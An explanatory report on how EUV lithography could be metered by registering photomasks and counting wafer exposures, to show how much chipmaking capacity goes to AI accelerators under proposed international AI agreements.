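# Metering EUV lithography by photomask and exposure to show which products it is used for

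## How EUV lithography is used to make chips

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of advanced chips, including AI accelerators (processors built to train and run AI models), phone processors, PC chips and some memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the commercial machines, and only a handful of chipmakers run them in volume. EUV is therefore an obvious place to measure how much of the world's chipmaking goes into AI.

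The same EUV machine can print an accelerator and a phone processor on the same day, so counting machines does not show which products they are used for. A meter for EUV would start from the photomask, the plate that carries the pattern of one layer of a chip. It would register each photomask, tie it to a declared product, count the wafers that the factory exposes through it, and divide the totals among product types. This meter is hypothetical; published proposals for monitoring chip production cover parts of it, but none appears to set out the whole.

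### One wafer through one EUV layer

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon on which a factory builds many chips at once. Each chip consists of patterned layers, one on top of another. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, going from a bare wafer to a finished chip takes up to six months and hundreds of steps. The core of the process is a cycle that repeats for every layer.

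Wafers move through the factory in batches called lots. A lot usually has up to 25 wafers, which all share one identifier. Software called the manufacturing execution system (MES) routes each lot from machine to machine, specifies what each machine should run and records the result.

The cycle begins with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor over the whole wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical usually called resist. The lot then goes to the EUV scanner for printing.

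The factory loads a photomask, also called a mask or reticle, into the scanner. In older kinds of lithography, light shines through the mask, but nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so EUV masks work as mirrors. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering describes this change as a source of new kinds of defect. More mirrors shrink the image reflected from the mask and focus it on a small rectangle of the wafer called the field, which may hold one large chip or several copies of a smaller one. As ASML's *Lithography principles* explains, the scanner then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. It repeats this until the copies fill the wafer. An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer with one mask.

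ASML rates its NXE:3800E scanner at 220 wafers an hour, or one pass about every 16 seconds. In the same report, chief executive Christophe Fouquet gives 230, but 220 fits better with ASML's stated 37% improvement over the previous model, the NXE:3600D, which processes 160 an hour.

A scanner's actual speed depends on the dose, which is the light energy, in millijoules, that each square centimetre of wafer receives. Little EUV light reaches the wafer. Larry Melvin, an engineer at the chip-design software company Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering that each of a scanner's six mirrors absorbs roughly 40% of the light, which would leave about 5% after all six. A resist that needs a higher dose makes the scanner spend longer on each field, so fewer wafers come out per hour. Two products can therefore take a thousand EUV passes each but use different amounts of scanner time. A meter would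 need to count scanner-hours (one hour of one scanner's working time) as well as passes.

The wafer goes from the scanner to baking and developing. The developer washes away part of the resist, depending on where the light struck, and the rest forms a stencil. Reactive gases then etch the film where the stencil leaves it bare. For some layers, the factory also bombards the wafer with ions to adjust the silicon's electrical properties. Finally, a machine strips off the leftover resist, and the wafer is ready for the next layer.

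Different layers of a chip need different masks. All the masks for one version of a chip design make up a mask set, which a factory can reuse for many wafers. Only some of the masks in a set are for EUV. According to ASML, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older method with longer wavelengths, still prints most layers in microchips. Chipmakers keep EUV for the layers with the smallest features. An EUV meter would therefore cover only a fraction of the masks in a factory, but that is enough to detect any design with at least one EUV layer. It would not detect a chip that a factory prints entirely with DUV by exposing the finest layers several times.

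A single EUV layer can take more than one EUV pass. The most demanding patterns can take two or three exposures, each through its own mask, although ASML recommends EUV to its customers on the ground that it needs only one exposure per layer where DUV needs several. ASML presents its newest scanners partly as a way to reduce these extra exposures. These "high-NA" machines have a numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how well the optics gather and focus light, of 0.55, compared with 0.33 in the standard "low-NA" machines. A meter that counted layers would miss the extra exposures, so it has to count passes.

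### Who designs chips, who prints them and who supplies the scanners

Companies that run EUV scanners do not always design the chips they make. A foundry makes chips that its customers design. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and its customers include Nvidia and AMD, which design AI accelerators but have no advanced chip factories of their own. An integrated device manufacturer designs and makes its own chips, as Intel does with its processors.

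The major memory makers are integrated too. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States design and produce their own DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, which keeps data only while the power is on. They also stack DRAM chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators. Some companies combine the integrated and foundry models. Samsung runs a foundry as well as its memory business, and Intel sells foundry services to other designers.

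These companies run nearly all of the world's EUV production. Semiconductor Engineering counted five manufacturers using EUV in high volume: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron. A sixth, the Japanese company Rapidus, has installed an NXE:3800E at its Hokkaido factory and plans volume production in 2027.

Making one accelerator usually involves EUV scanners at more than one of these companies, since a foundry prints the processor and a memory maker prints the HBM. It is less clear how much EUV is used for the memory. Semiconductor Engineering described EUV use in HBM as selective, mainly for logic and peripheral circuits, with DUV dominant for the memory cells. ASML reported that DRAM makers adopted more EUV during 2025 as the cost of each exposure fell, so the memory share is probably growing.

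The supply of new scanners is small and rising fast. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Overclock3D's *ASML targets 25%+ increase in EUV machine shipments to meet memory demand* (2026). That includes high-NA machines, and ASML booked revenue for four of those in the year, which suggests about 44 were low-NA. In July, ASML (2026) gave its 2026 capacity as around 65 low-NA systems. It planned to add 30% for 2027, which would make about 85, and was investigating a further 30% for 2028, or about 110. Sales can differ from capacity. HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) reported 17 EUV systems sold in the third quarter of 2026.

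ASML warned in October that, even with this growth, its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). The company is now looking at ways to go beyond the planned expansion for 2028, as Nordqvist reported in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026). While scanners remain this scarce, a chipmaker that uses more scanner hours for one product has fewer left for others, so the division of hours among products shows a good deal about what the industry is choosing to make.

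### Why the mask identifies the design and the scanner does not

A verifier, the body that would receive and check the meter's records, could estimate total output only roughly from a complete list of the world's EUV scanners and their locations. An NXE:3800E is more than a third faster than the model before it. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up scanners already in customers' factories, so capacity can grow without new ones.

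The list would be even less useful for identifying products. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* describes the NXE:3800E as a scanner for both 2-nanometre logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and leading-edge DRAM. A scanner's location helps somewhat, because the largest manufacturers make logic and memory in separate factories, so a scanner in a memory factory is presumably printing memory. But the DRAM it prints may go into HBM for accelerators or into ordinary laptops. Location is even less informative in a foundry's logic factory, because Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips use the same 5- and 3-nanometre generations of manufacturing technology as phone processors. Switching a scanner from one to the other requires only a new mask and new settings.

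The design that makes a chip an accelerator or a modem reaches the wafer in the light from the mask. Deposition and etching add no information about the design, because deposition covers the whole wafer with the same film and etching removes whatever the resist leaves bare.

*Fab Forensics*, by Bloom, Narahari and Simha, describes how a chip design gets onto the masks. The paper is about protecting designs from dishonest factory employees, but a meter would have to follow the same path. The designer's software turns the circuit into a file of geometric shapes. The foundry edits these shapes to suit its own machines, for instance by widening lines that are too fine to print. The final file then drives the machine that writes the masks, which "commit the IP to its physical form" (IP is the intellectual property in the design). After that, changing the chip requires a new mask, not just an edit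 to the file. The paper describes masks that block light, whereas EUV masks reflect it, but the step from file to fixed pattern is the same.

Because the foundry edits the designer's file, the pattern on the mask is not an exact copy of it. A verifier could not match the two by simple comparison and would need some record of the steps in between. Bloom and colleagues judge that a stolen set of masks would probably be of little use in a factory with different technology. If they are right, a mask set is tied in practice to one manufacturer's process as well as to one design, and relatively few factories could use it for unrecorded exposures.

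The mask shows which design a factory printed, but someone still has to state what the design is for. Two accelerators from different companies have entirely different masks, and an inspector looking at a single layer would see dense geometry with no obvious sign of its purpose. The same design may also end up in more than one kind of product.

### The three facts a meter must join

To attribute EUV capacity to products, a meter has to connect these facts for every EUV pass:

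- which mask was in the scanner;
- how many wafers the scanner exposed through that mask;
- what product the mask belongs to.

If a mask for one layer of an AI accelerator is used to expose 10,000 wafers in a quarter, the meter adds 10,000 EUV passes to the total for accelerators. It does the same for every other EUV mask in that accelerator's set, and for every other set in the factory. A wafer returns to the scanners for each EUV layer, so it is counted many times. This repeated counting is correct because each pass uses scanner capacity.

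The verifier needs all three of these facts. If a factory reported its masks and their products but no wafer counts, the verifier couldn't tell whether a given mask had printed a hundred wafers or a hundred thousand. Bloom and colleagues point to a version of this problem that already worries chip designers, called overbuilding, in which factory workers make more chips than the customer ordered and sell the surplus as counterfeits. The extra chips can come from legitimate masks, so only the quantity reveals the fraud. Wafer counts without masks would show how busy the scanners were but not what they printed. With masks and wafer counts but no products, the verifier would know exactly how many wafers had been printed with each of several hundred or several thousand patterns, but not which products the patterns were for.

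Foundries and memory makers also differ in who holds the information. A foundry knows which masks it loaded and how many wafers it ran, while its customer knows best what the chip is for. A verifier could ask each of them separately and compare the answers. A memory maker holds all of this information itself and has no outside customer for the design who could contradict its account.

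## Proposals to monitor chip production and what they say about masks and exposures

Most proposals for monitoring chip factories come from researchers who study how countries could verify an international agreement on AI. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that fewer than 20 factories can make them. They consider it more reliable to follow chips from the factory than to search for secret data centres, partly because developers will probably be able to spread one training run over many small sites.

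None of these proposals has been implemented. None appears to describe a full EUV meter, but several include something close to one of its parts.

### Measuring how much a factory makes

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examines how a country could secretly make AI chips. One way is to declare its chip-making machines truthfully but under-report what they produce. To catch this, Baker suggests monitoring production with instruments on the machines or their power systems. Inspectors could also look for purchases of materials that the declared output does not explain, and check what leaves the site. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar checks at missile plants in 1987. Checking what leaves a site works less well for chips, because a missile needs a large vehicle, while one person can carry a box of 25 wafers.

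Of the instruments in these proposals, Baker's is the closest to an exposure counter. On an EUV scanner, it could count EUV passes. But it would measure only the quantity of production, so a factory that prints both accelerators and phone processors could report the correct total while misstating how much of each it made. Baker describes the system to show that methods with precedents in nuclear arms control could work, and states that it is not a policy suggestion.

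Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest a cruder method that needs no instruments. Inspectors would use a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on its output. For example, an NXE:3800E running all year at its rated 220 wafers an hour would complete about 1.9 million EUV passes. If each wafer needed 20 passes (a round number for illustration), one scanner could process at most about 96,000 wafers a year. The real figure would be lower, since scanners stop for maintenance and some layers need a high dose.

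Inspectors could use a bound like this to catch a factory that declared an impossibly high output, but it would do little to catch one that declared too little, and it would not help them tell products apart. Wasil and colleagues also acknowledge that a country could hide manufacturing capacity from inspectors.

### Checking which designs a factory makes

Inspectors could examine a factory's chips to find out what it is making. Wasil and colleagues suggest taking samples, perhaps midway through production, to check for any features that an agreement requires. Scher and Thiergart would also have inspectors evaluate the chip designs, then confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match them.

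Random sampling can be quite effective. If a verifier tests a fraction *p* of all chips and *n* of them are illegitimate, the chance of testing at least one illegitimate chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, which a verifier would have a 63% chance of catching by testing one chip in every 1,000. The calculation assumes that the verifier can sample from everything the factory made. If the factory hides some lots, sampling the rest will not detect any illegitimate chips in those lots, so the verifier still needs an independent count of the wafers.

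Scher and Thiergart also propose that important production facilities register with a central verifier. Firms would record each time components were transferred or stored, a practice called chain of custody. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track major equipment, including EUV scanners. Inspectors, cameras and staff interviews would help establish whether a factory had the capacity it claimed and whether it was making anything unauthorised. The chain of custody could in principle include photomasks, but Scher and Thiergart leave the details of production tracking to future work.

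*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes closer to a register of masks. It gives two examples of rules that factory inspections could verify, one limiting the number of chips a factory makes and the other allowing it to make only authorised designs. To verify the rule on designs, inspectors would need some way to recognise a design inside the factory, which a mask register could provide. The paper does not explain how inspectors would recognise designs. It rates the technology for factory inspections as "medium", meaning that it needs significant work before it can be used.

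Aarne and Petrie's report is about flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, in which a secure "guarantee processor" attached to an AI chip proves or enforces how the chip is used. Countries would have to trust that nobody had sabotaged these processors during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest locking some of the factory's equipment to the approved design, which would be stricter than an inspection. A representative of an international body would have to authorise each machine before it could make a different design.

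A lock that requires permission for each mask change suits a factory that makes a single standard product. It would be impractical at a foundry, which prints many designs and changes masks often. A lock might work at a foundry if the international body approved each mask set once and the scanner then accepted those masks at any time. That would go well beyond what Aarne and Petrie propose, and it would require a register of masks. Such a lock, together with a wafer count, would supply much of the data for an EUV meter.

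Aarne and Petrie propose a lighter system for factories in general. The factories and some of their manufacturing equipment would be registered, and inspectors would make random visits to check that each machine was on its registered production line and that the lines were not making unregistered AI chips.

Two papers from April 2026 focus on whether chips can be trusted. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey the ways an attacker could compromise a chip between design and manufacture. They conclude that no single technique protects against all of them, and recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips. They also favour neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving ways of sharing data, both of which would be useful for a meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers governance mechanisms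 built into AI chips and warns that a state could insert a backdoor at a foundry and spread it through a whole production run. Checks against sabotage do not measure quantity, so a factory could pass them and still make ten times as many accelerators as it declared.

The blogger nacicankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC's records of chip identities could help inspectors trace individual chips from the factory to where they are in use. Each chip would carry an electronic serial number. This could give a good count of finished accelerators, but it would measure EUV use only indirectly. If half the chips on a wafer are defective, each working chip takes twice as many EUV passes as it would on a perfect wafer.

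### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed legal text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and keep nearly all AI chips in monitored facilities.

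Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of chip production, from the fabrication of logic chips and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly. It would also track each AI chip until it was installed in a declared data centre. A factory that could not feasibly be monitored would have to stop making AI chips, which would give chipmakers a strong reason to accept some form of meter.

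Other advanced chips would be regulated much more lightly. Member countries could trade them freely with each other, though sales to non-members would need authorisation. The coalition's Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips were made each year, to prevent any country from stockpiling them and then leaving the agreement. A factory that made both kinds of chip would therefore have to show how much of its production was for AI.

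Article VI mentions neither masks nor exposures. It leaves the monitoring methods and the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that has yet to be written. The notes to the article describe AI chips as "easily differentiated" from smartphone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but the discussion of precedents says that a chip's function is hard to judge from its outward characteristics.

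Both statements can be true at different stages of production. A wafer in the middle of fabrication does not yet have the HBM that sits beside the processor in a finished accelerator. The matrix circuits are in the design from the start, so an expert with access to the full design could find them. An inspector on the factory floor would see only wafers and lot numbers, and would need a record linking them to the design.

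The distinction is harder to make for memory, because the scanners that print HBM, whose fabrication the draft would monitor, also print ordinary DRAM. The masks would show which of the two was being made only if their designs differed and the memory maker declared them correctly.

Scher and colleagues also consider a total ban on new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. They point out that inspectors would still have to make sure that the factories still operating made only other kinds of chip.

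### Which rules need mask records

Whether a verifier needs to meter individual masks depends on what the agreement restricts.

| Rule | What the verifier must find out | Does it need mask records? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the number of EUV scanners | How many scanners there are and where | No |
| A halt to all advanced chip production | Whether the factories are running | No |
| A cap on total EUV use | Passes or scanner-hours for all products together | No |
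| A cap on AI chips | How much of the output is AI chips | Yes, unless the verifier can count finished chips reliably |
| A cap on EUV use that exempts phone processors | How many scanner-hours went to phones | Yes |

Counting a factory's scanners is enough to verify compliance only if the limit applies to scanners or the factory has too few to exceed it. Suppose a factory could make a million accelerators a year if it made nothing else, and an agreement allows it 300,000. A verifier could tell from the scanner count that the factory was able to exceed the limit, but would have to know how the factory divided its production to tell whether it had.

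An alternative to metering masks is to count AI chips after packaging, when they are easiest to recognise. This would be simpler and would reveal less about the factory. It would be enough if every chip went through a packaging plant that the verifier watched, but a chipmaker could cheat by sending some wafers to a secret plant.

Unfalsified mask records would reveal the missing wafers, because they would show more passes with the accelerator's masks than were needed to make the finished chips. Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison when they check a plant's declared stock of material. Mask records would also give earlier warning of a switch from phone chips to accelerators, which might not show up at the packaging plant for months because wafers take so long to finish.

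Exemptions are also difficult because someone has to define the exempt product and decide which designs qualify. A US export rule for foundries already does this for some chips. The more generous the exemption, the more a chipmaker gains by describing an accelerator as something else.

### The Dutch argument over who may buy scanners

Governments could also try to influence the use of EUV by restricting who can buy the scanners. Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued for this in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* in 2026. *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (van Gerven, 2026) summarises their proposal, which would let ASML sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target was Elon Musk and his planned chip venture, Terafab.

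Van Gerven, an editor at the Dutch technology magazine *Bits&Chips*, shares their concern that AI is advancing faster than governments can establish democratic oversight. But he rejects export restrictions as the solution and argues that only international agreements can meaningfully constrain AI.

Maheshwari and Barten's proposal has the advantage that a buyer refused by ASML cannot get EUV scanners from anyone else. The Netherlands has already used this power, blocking exports of EUV scanners to China since 2019. A sales ban also requires no access to anyone's factory.

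Blocking sales of EUV scanners is an imprecise way to control AI, however, because most companies that buy them print chips for many uses, and a foundry may serve AI developers with very different safety practices. If ASML refused to supply Terafab, Musk's companies could still order chips from a foundry that already had scanners, although they would have to compete for its capacity. The Dutch government could instead allow a sale on condition that the buyer limited its production of AI chips. Mask records would help enforce such a condition, but only if the buyer kept giving inspectors access after the scanner arrived.

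### AI chips made without EUV

An EUV meter would miss the AI chips that China already makes entirely with DUV lithography. SMIC, China's leading foundry, was producing and selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV scanners, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

SMIC uses immersion DUV machines, which improve the resolution of 193-nanometre light by passing it through a layer of water. The company exposes the most critical layers two to four times. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, about a dozen of which need these repeated exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many scanner-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

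The extra exposures raise costs and cause more defects. For SMIC's 5-nanometre process, Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that production costs 40–50% more than at TSMC and that as few as 20% of the chips work. Such high costs and low yields would discourage an ordinary commercial foundry, but SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have been willing to accept them.

China also has plenty of machines. ASML shipped 129 suitable immersion systems in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that Chinese companies received about 90 of them. At 275 wafers an hour, the lower end of the machines' speed range, each could make up to 2.4 million passes a year. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that these 90 machines alone could support several million 7-nanometre wafers, and expect that China's whole fleet could print the 1.6 million processor dies (individual chips cut from a wafer) that Huawei wants in 2026.

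The estimate of several million wafers is for potential output. The number of passes per machine assumes that it never stops, and Chinese factories also need these machines for ordinary chips. Fedasiuk and Torres are also arguing for tighter export controls, which gives them a reason to emphasise what the machines could do. But Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies would require only a small part of that potential. A wafer holds roughly 60 dies of the largest size a scanner can print, so if only 20% of them worked, the target would take about 130,000 wafers.

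For now, the gap in an EUV meter's coverage is small. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's production at 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. The gap would matter more under an agreement that restricted only EUV production. If the agreement cut the output of EUV-made AI chips by 90% and did not limit DUV, a DUV output equal to 2% of the original EUV total would become about a sixth of all remaining AI chip output.

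The draft agreement on superintelligence avoids this problem by covering AI chips no matter which machines print them. Metering could avoid it too by including DUV masks, but at much greater expense. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024, compared with 48 EUV machines in 2025, and factories around the world use DUV for products unrelated to AI. The verifier could start with the immersion machines, but would still have to separate a few AI designs from a very large number of others.

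## Registering photomasks

EUV masks are rare enough for a verifier to register every one. In 2019 the eBeam Initiative, an industry group for companies involved in making masks, surveyed 11 mask makers. They reported 599,536 masks, of which 2,789 were for EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

The number must be much higher now. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, gave several reasons in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025). Chipmakers print more layers with EUV, they need spare masks while others are being cleaned, and EUV masks wear out quickly. A current total is hard to find, partly because most EUV masks come from chipmakers' own mask shops, while the industry association SEMI tracks unit sales only for merchant suppliers, which sell masks to other companies. But even ten times the 2019 figure would be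 only about 28,000 masks a year, or 76 a day worldwide. A registry could easily handle that many entries, but it would be harder to make sure that the entries are true and that no mask is missing.

### From design file to retired mask

A mask begins as the designer's layout file, a set of geometric shapes. The industry has largely moved from GDS II, a 1978 format for these files, to the newer OASIS (Hoag 2024, *Left of Fab*). The designer keeps the original file and the foundry receives a copy.

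The foundry's edits correct for printing distortions and may add assist features, which are too small to print but help neighbouring shapes print sharply. The mask can therefore contain shapes that appear neither in the designer's file nor on the wafer. The foundry holds the corrected file and usually treats its correction methods as trade secrets.

The mask starts as a blank, a six-inch square of glass with coatings that reflect EUV light and a top layer that absorbs it. The supplier records the blank's serial number and any defects. At the mask shop, a machine draws the pattern in resist with electron beams, which takes around twelve hours. The machine's log can show which file was drawn on which blank.

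After writing a mask, the mask shop etches, cleans, measures, inspects and repairs it (Reita, 2006). The shop keeps the inspection images and the list of repairs. Inspection increasingly uses EUV light, which shows the mask much as it will appear in the scanner. Experts surveyed in *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024) expected the share of EUV masks inspected this way to rise from 30% in 2023 to 63% in 2026. In the 2019 survey, an advanced mask took 11 days on average to make, so a verifier could learn of a new mask well before the factory used it.

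The factory stores the finished mask and loads it into a scanner when a lot needs it. Workers periodically remove the mask for cleaning, then check that it still prints correctly. A thin membrane called a pellicle can keep particles off the mask, but it also absorbs some light and slows the scanner, so many chipmakers have been slow to adopt pellicles. In the eBeam Initiative's 2025 survey, 57% of respondents said a pellicle would make an EUV mask last up to three times as long. The factory scraps a mask when it wears out or its product is discontinued.

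| Stage | Main records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Original layout file | Designer, with a copy at the foundry |
| Correction | Corrected file and history of edits | Foundry or memory maker |
| Blank | Serial number and defect map | Blank supplier and mask shop |
| Writing | Log linking the file to the blank | Mask shop |
| Inspection and repair | Images, defect list and repair log | Mask shop |
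| Use and cleaning | Location, loading and cleaning history | Factory |
| Retirement | Scrap record | Factory or mask shop |

A foundry with its own mask shop holds nearly all of these records. Outside the foundry, only the designer and the blank supplier have their own records. A memory maker designs its own chips, so only its blank supplier is independent.

### Where a registry could attach

Mask shops are the obvious place to register masks, but most belong to the companies that the verifier would be checking. Chan-Uk Jeon, who ran mask development at Samsung before joining the mask supplier Tekscend Photomask, told the 2025 panel that chipmakers' own shops make most EUV masks. TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK hynix and Micron all have their own shops. Merchant suppliers are also equipping themselves to make advanced masks. Tekscend, for instance, has installed an advanced writing machine at the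 AMTC, a mask centre in Dresden.

These companies get their blanks from very few outside suppliers. HOYA, a Japanese company, claims an "exceptionally high market share" in its *Review of Operations* and calls itself the primary supplier for leading-edge EUV. In its *Integrated Report 2026* (2026), AGC, also Japanese, ranks itself second in the world by sales and names HOYA as its only competitor in EUV blanks. These two companies could probably tell a verifier where almost every new EUV blank went. But HOYA expects that customers may gradually turn to more suppliers. New suppliers would have to join the registry, or a chipmaker could buy unrecorded blanks from them.

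With the suppliers' delivery records, the verifier could try to account for every blank. Suppose a chipmaker receives 1,000 blanks in a quarter. It registers 860 masks, shows inspectors 85 that failed during manufacture and has 45 unused blanks in stock. That leaves 10 blanks unexplained. Ten blanks might not be enough for a full set of masks, but a similar shortfall every quarter would soon add up to a full set.

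The machines that write EUV masks also come from few suppliers. In Fujimura and Willis's survey, 95% of respondents agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers, which draw with many electron beams at once. Semiconductor Engineering's *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins* named two vendors, the Japanese company NuFlare and the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel had bought. IMS engineers Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026) argue in *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* that older machines have reached fundamental limits in speed and accuracy. IMS has an interest in that conclusion, and a chipmaker willing to wait might still write a few EUV masks on an older machine.

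At twelve hours per mask, one machine can write at most 730 masks a year, so fewer than 40 machines running nonstop could write 28,000. The vendors could fit each machine with a secure log that records the blank's serial number and identifies the file.

Registration would probably work best if the blank supplier opened an entry when it shipped a blank and the mask shop completed the entry when it wrote the pattern. The verifier could then use the supplier's record to help find missing masks, and the writing log to see which patterns were written on the rest.

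A registry would also have to cover masks made before it began. Each chipmaker would declare its existing masks and unused blanks, and inspectors would check the declaration against past delivery records and the contents of the mask stores. Older delivery records may be incomplete, so this first inventory would be the easiest time to hide a mask. The risk would shrink as old masks wore out and old designs lost their value.

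### What an entry would contain

None of the published proposals for monitoring chip production specifies an entry for a mask. The one below is a suggestion, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mask identifier | 0048213 | Identifies one physical mask |
| Blank serial number | H-7712094 | Links the mask to the supplier's delivery record |
| Layer | Metal 2, exposure 1 of 2 | Shows which EUV pass uses the mask |
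| Mask set | 3391 | Links the mask to a design and its declared product |
| Revision | A and B | Lists the versions of the design that use the mask |
| Copy | 2 of 3 | Separates duplicates with the same pattern |
| Layout hash | 9f3c…07e1 | Identifies the exact file that the shop wrote |
| Designs and areas | One design, whole field | Allows for masks shared between products |
| Owner | Designer Y, held by foundry X | Shows who must answer for the mask |
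| Repairs | 1, with date and location | Explains differences between mask and file |
| Retirement date | Empty until the mask is scrapped | Shows when exposures should stop |

A company declares one product for each mask set, so it can't give the masks of one chip conflicting labels. At a foundry, the designer would separately confirm the mask set and revision.

The retirement date needs a physical check, because a chipmaker could report a mask as scrapped but keep it and use it for unrecorded wafers. Inspectors could watch the mask being broken, or the chipmaker could return the pieces to the blank supplier, which would check the serial number.

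### What a hash of the layout file proves

The layout hash would let a company register its file without revealing it. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to reconstruct a layout from its hash.

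An inspector could later visit the company, compute the hash of the layout file there and compare it with the hash in the registry. A match would show that the file was the one the company had registered, unaltered. The company would have to keep every file for at least as long as the mask was in use, because the inspector could not check the hash without the file.

A matching hash does not prove that the mask carries the pattern in the file. A dishonest mask shop could register the hash of a phone processor's layout file and write an accelerator's pattern onto the blank. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine some of the masks. Mask shops already compare images of a mask with its layout file to find defects, so inspectors could choose masks at random and watch the comparison.

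Hashes also cannot show that two designs are similar. If a company moved one shape by a nanometre, the file would get a new hash, and the registry could not tell from it that the design was almost the same as an earlier one. Files that describe the same shapes in different formats, such as GDS II and OASIS, also have different hashes. Curved shapes add further variation, because software can store a curve as one of several kinds of mathematical curve or as a chain of short straight lines, as Semiconductor Engineering's *eBeam Initiative At SPIE ALP 2026* (2026) describes. The simplest rule would be to hash the exact file that the writing machine receives.

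Bloom and colleagues propose a way to link that file to the designer's original by recording the foundry's edits. Each editing workstation would contain a trusted platform module, a security chip that computes hashes and signs them with a secret key. The module would start with a hash of the editing software and then add the designer's file and each batch of edits, along with who made them, where and when. At every step it would compute

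*h*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>old</sub> followed by the new data),

where *H* is the hash function. Each hash depends on everything before it, so nobody can alter an early edit without changing all the later hashes. The foundry would send the signed hashes and the edits to the designer, who could repeat the calculation. The same method would cover the conversion of the layout into separate masks. Finally, the module would add a serial number for the production run, and the mask could print this information in an unused part of the chip.

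Bloom and colleagues assume that the foundry's owner is honest, which a verifier could not do. The owner could tamper with the security chip or prepare a secret mask on a workstation without one. The system also sends the foundry's edits to the designer, which many foundries would resist. A neutral third party of the kind Ilhan and colleagues recommend could check the edits instead.

### Fingerprints that pass from mask to wafer

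Another way to connect a mask to its records is to give the mask a physical mark that also appears on the wafers it prints. *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask* (2024), a US patent by Karve, Muthinti and colleagues, describes marks that look like ordinary imperfections. The mask maker adds rows of bumps to the edges of some lines, and can vary how far the bumps stick out (1 to 50 nanometres), how far apart they are (1 to 1,000 nanometres) and whether those on opposite edges line up or alternate.

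A mask has billions of features, so someone copying it would struggle to find all the bumps. The patent recommends putting at least one group of bumps in each major component of the chip. A forger who copied the mask but replaced one component would then probably destroy the bumps in that component.

To check a wafer, the customer directs an electromagnetic signal at the places where the bumps should be. Software calculates three measures of roughness from the reflection and combines them into a signature, for instance by adding them. The customer compares this with the signature of a wafer printed earlier with the genuine mask. The patent suggests testing the first wafer of an order before the factory makes the rest, and testing later wafers at random in case someone swaps the mask.

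The patent gives an example with eleven combinations of measurements, each from a different pattern of bumps. If a mask had five marked places and each could carry any of these patterns, there would be 11<sup>5</sup>, or 161,051, possible fingerprints. That would be enough for every new EUV mask made over several years, including duplicates, to have its own. Under the patent, the mask maker can also store the bumps in a separate file from the circuit. Duplicates could then have different fingerprints while sharing one circuit file and one hash.

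The method may be harder to use with EUV. Standard EUV scanners shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size on the mask, so a 5-nanometre bump on the mask would be just over a nanometre on the wafer. Printed lines have random roughness on a similar scale. Bumps that are very close together would also blur into one another. Larger, more widely spaced bumps would print better but would be easier to find.

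A bigger problem is that most EUV masks come from the chipmaker's own shop. In the patent, the customer or a mask vendor that the customer trusts adds the bumps and then sends the mask to the factory. A chipmaker's own shop would know where the bumps were and could put the same ones on a secret second mask. Such fingerprints would protect a foundry's customers against mistakes and outside forgers, but would not protect a verifier against the foundry.

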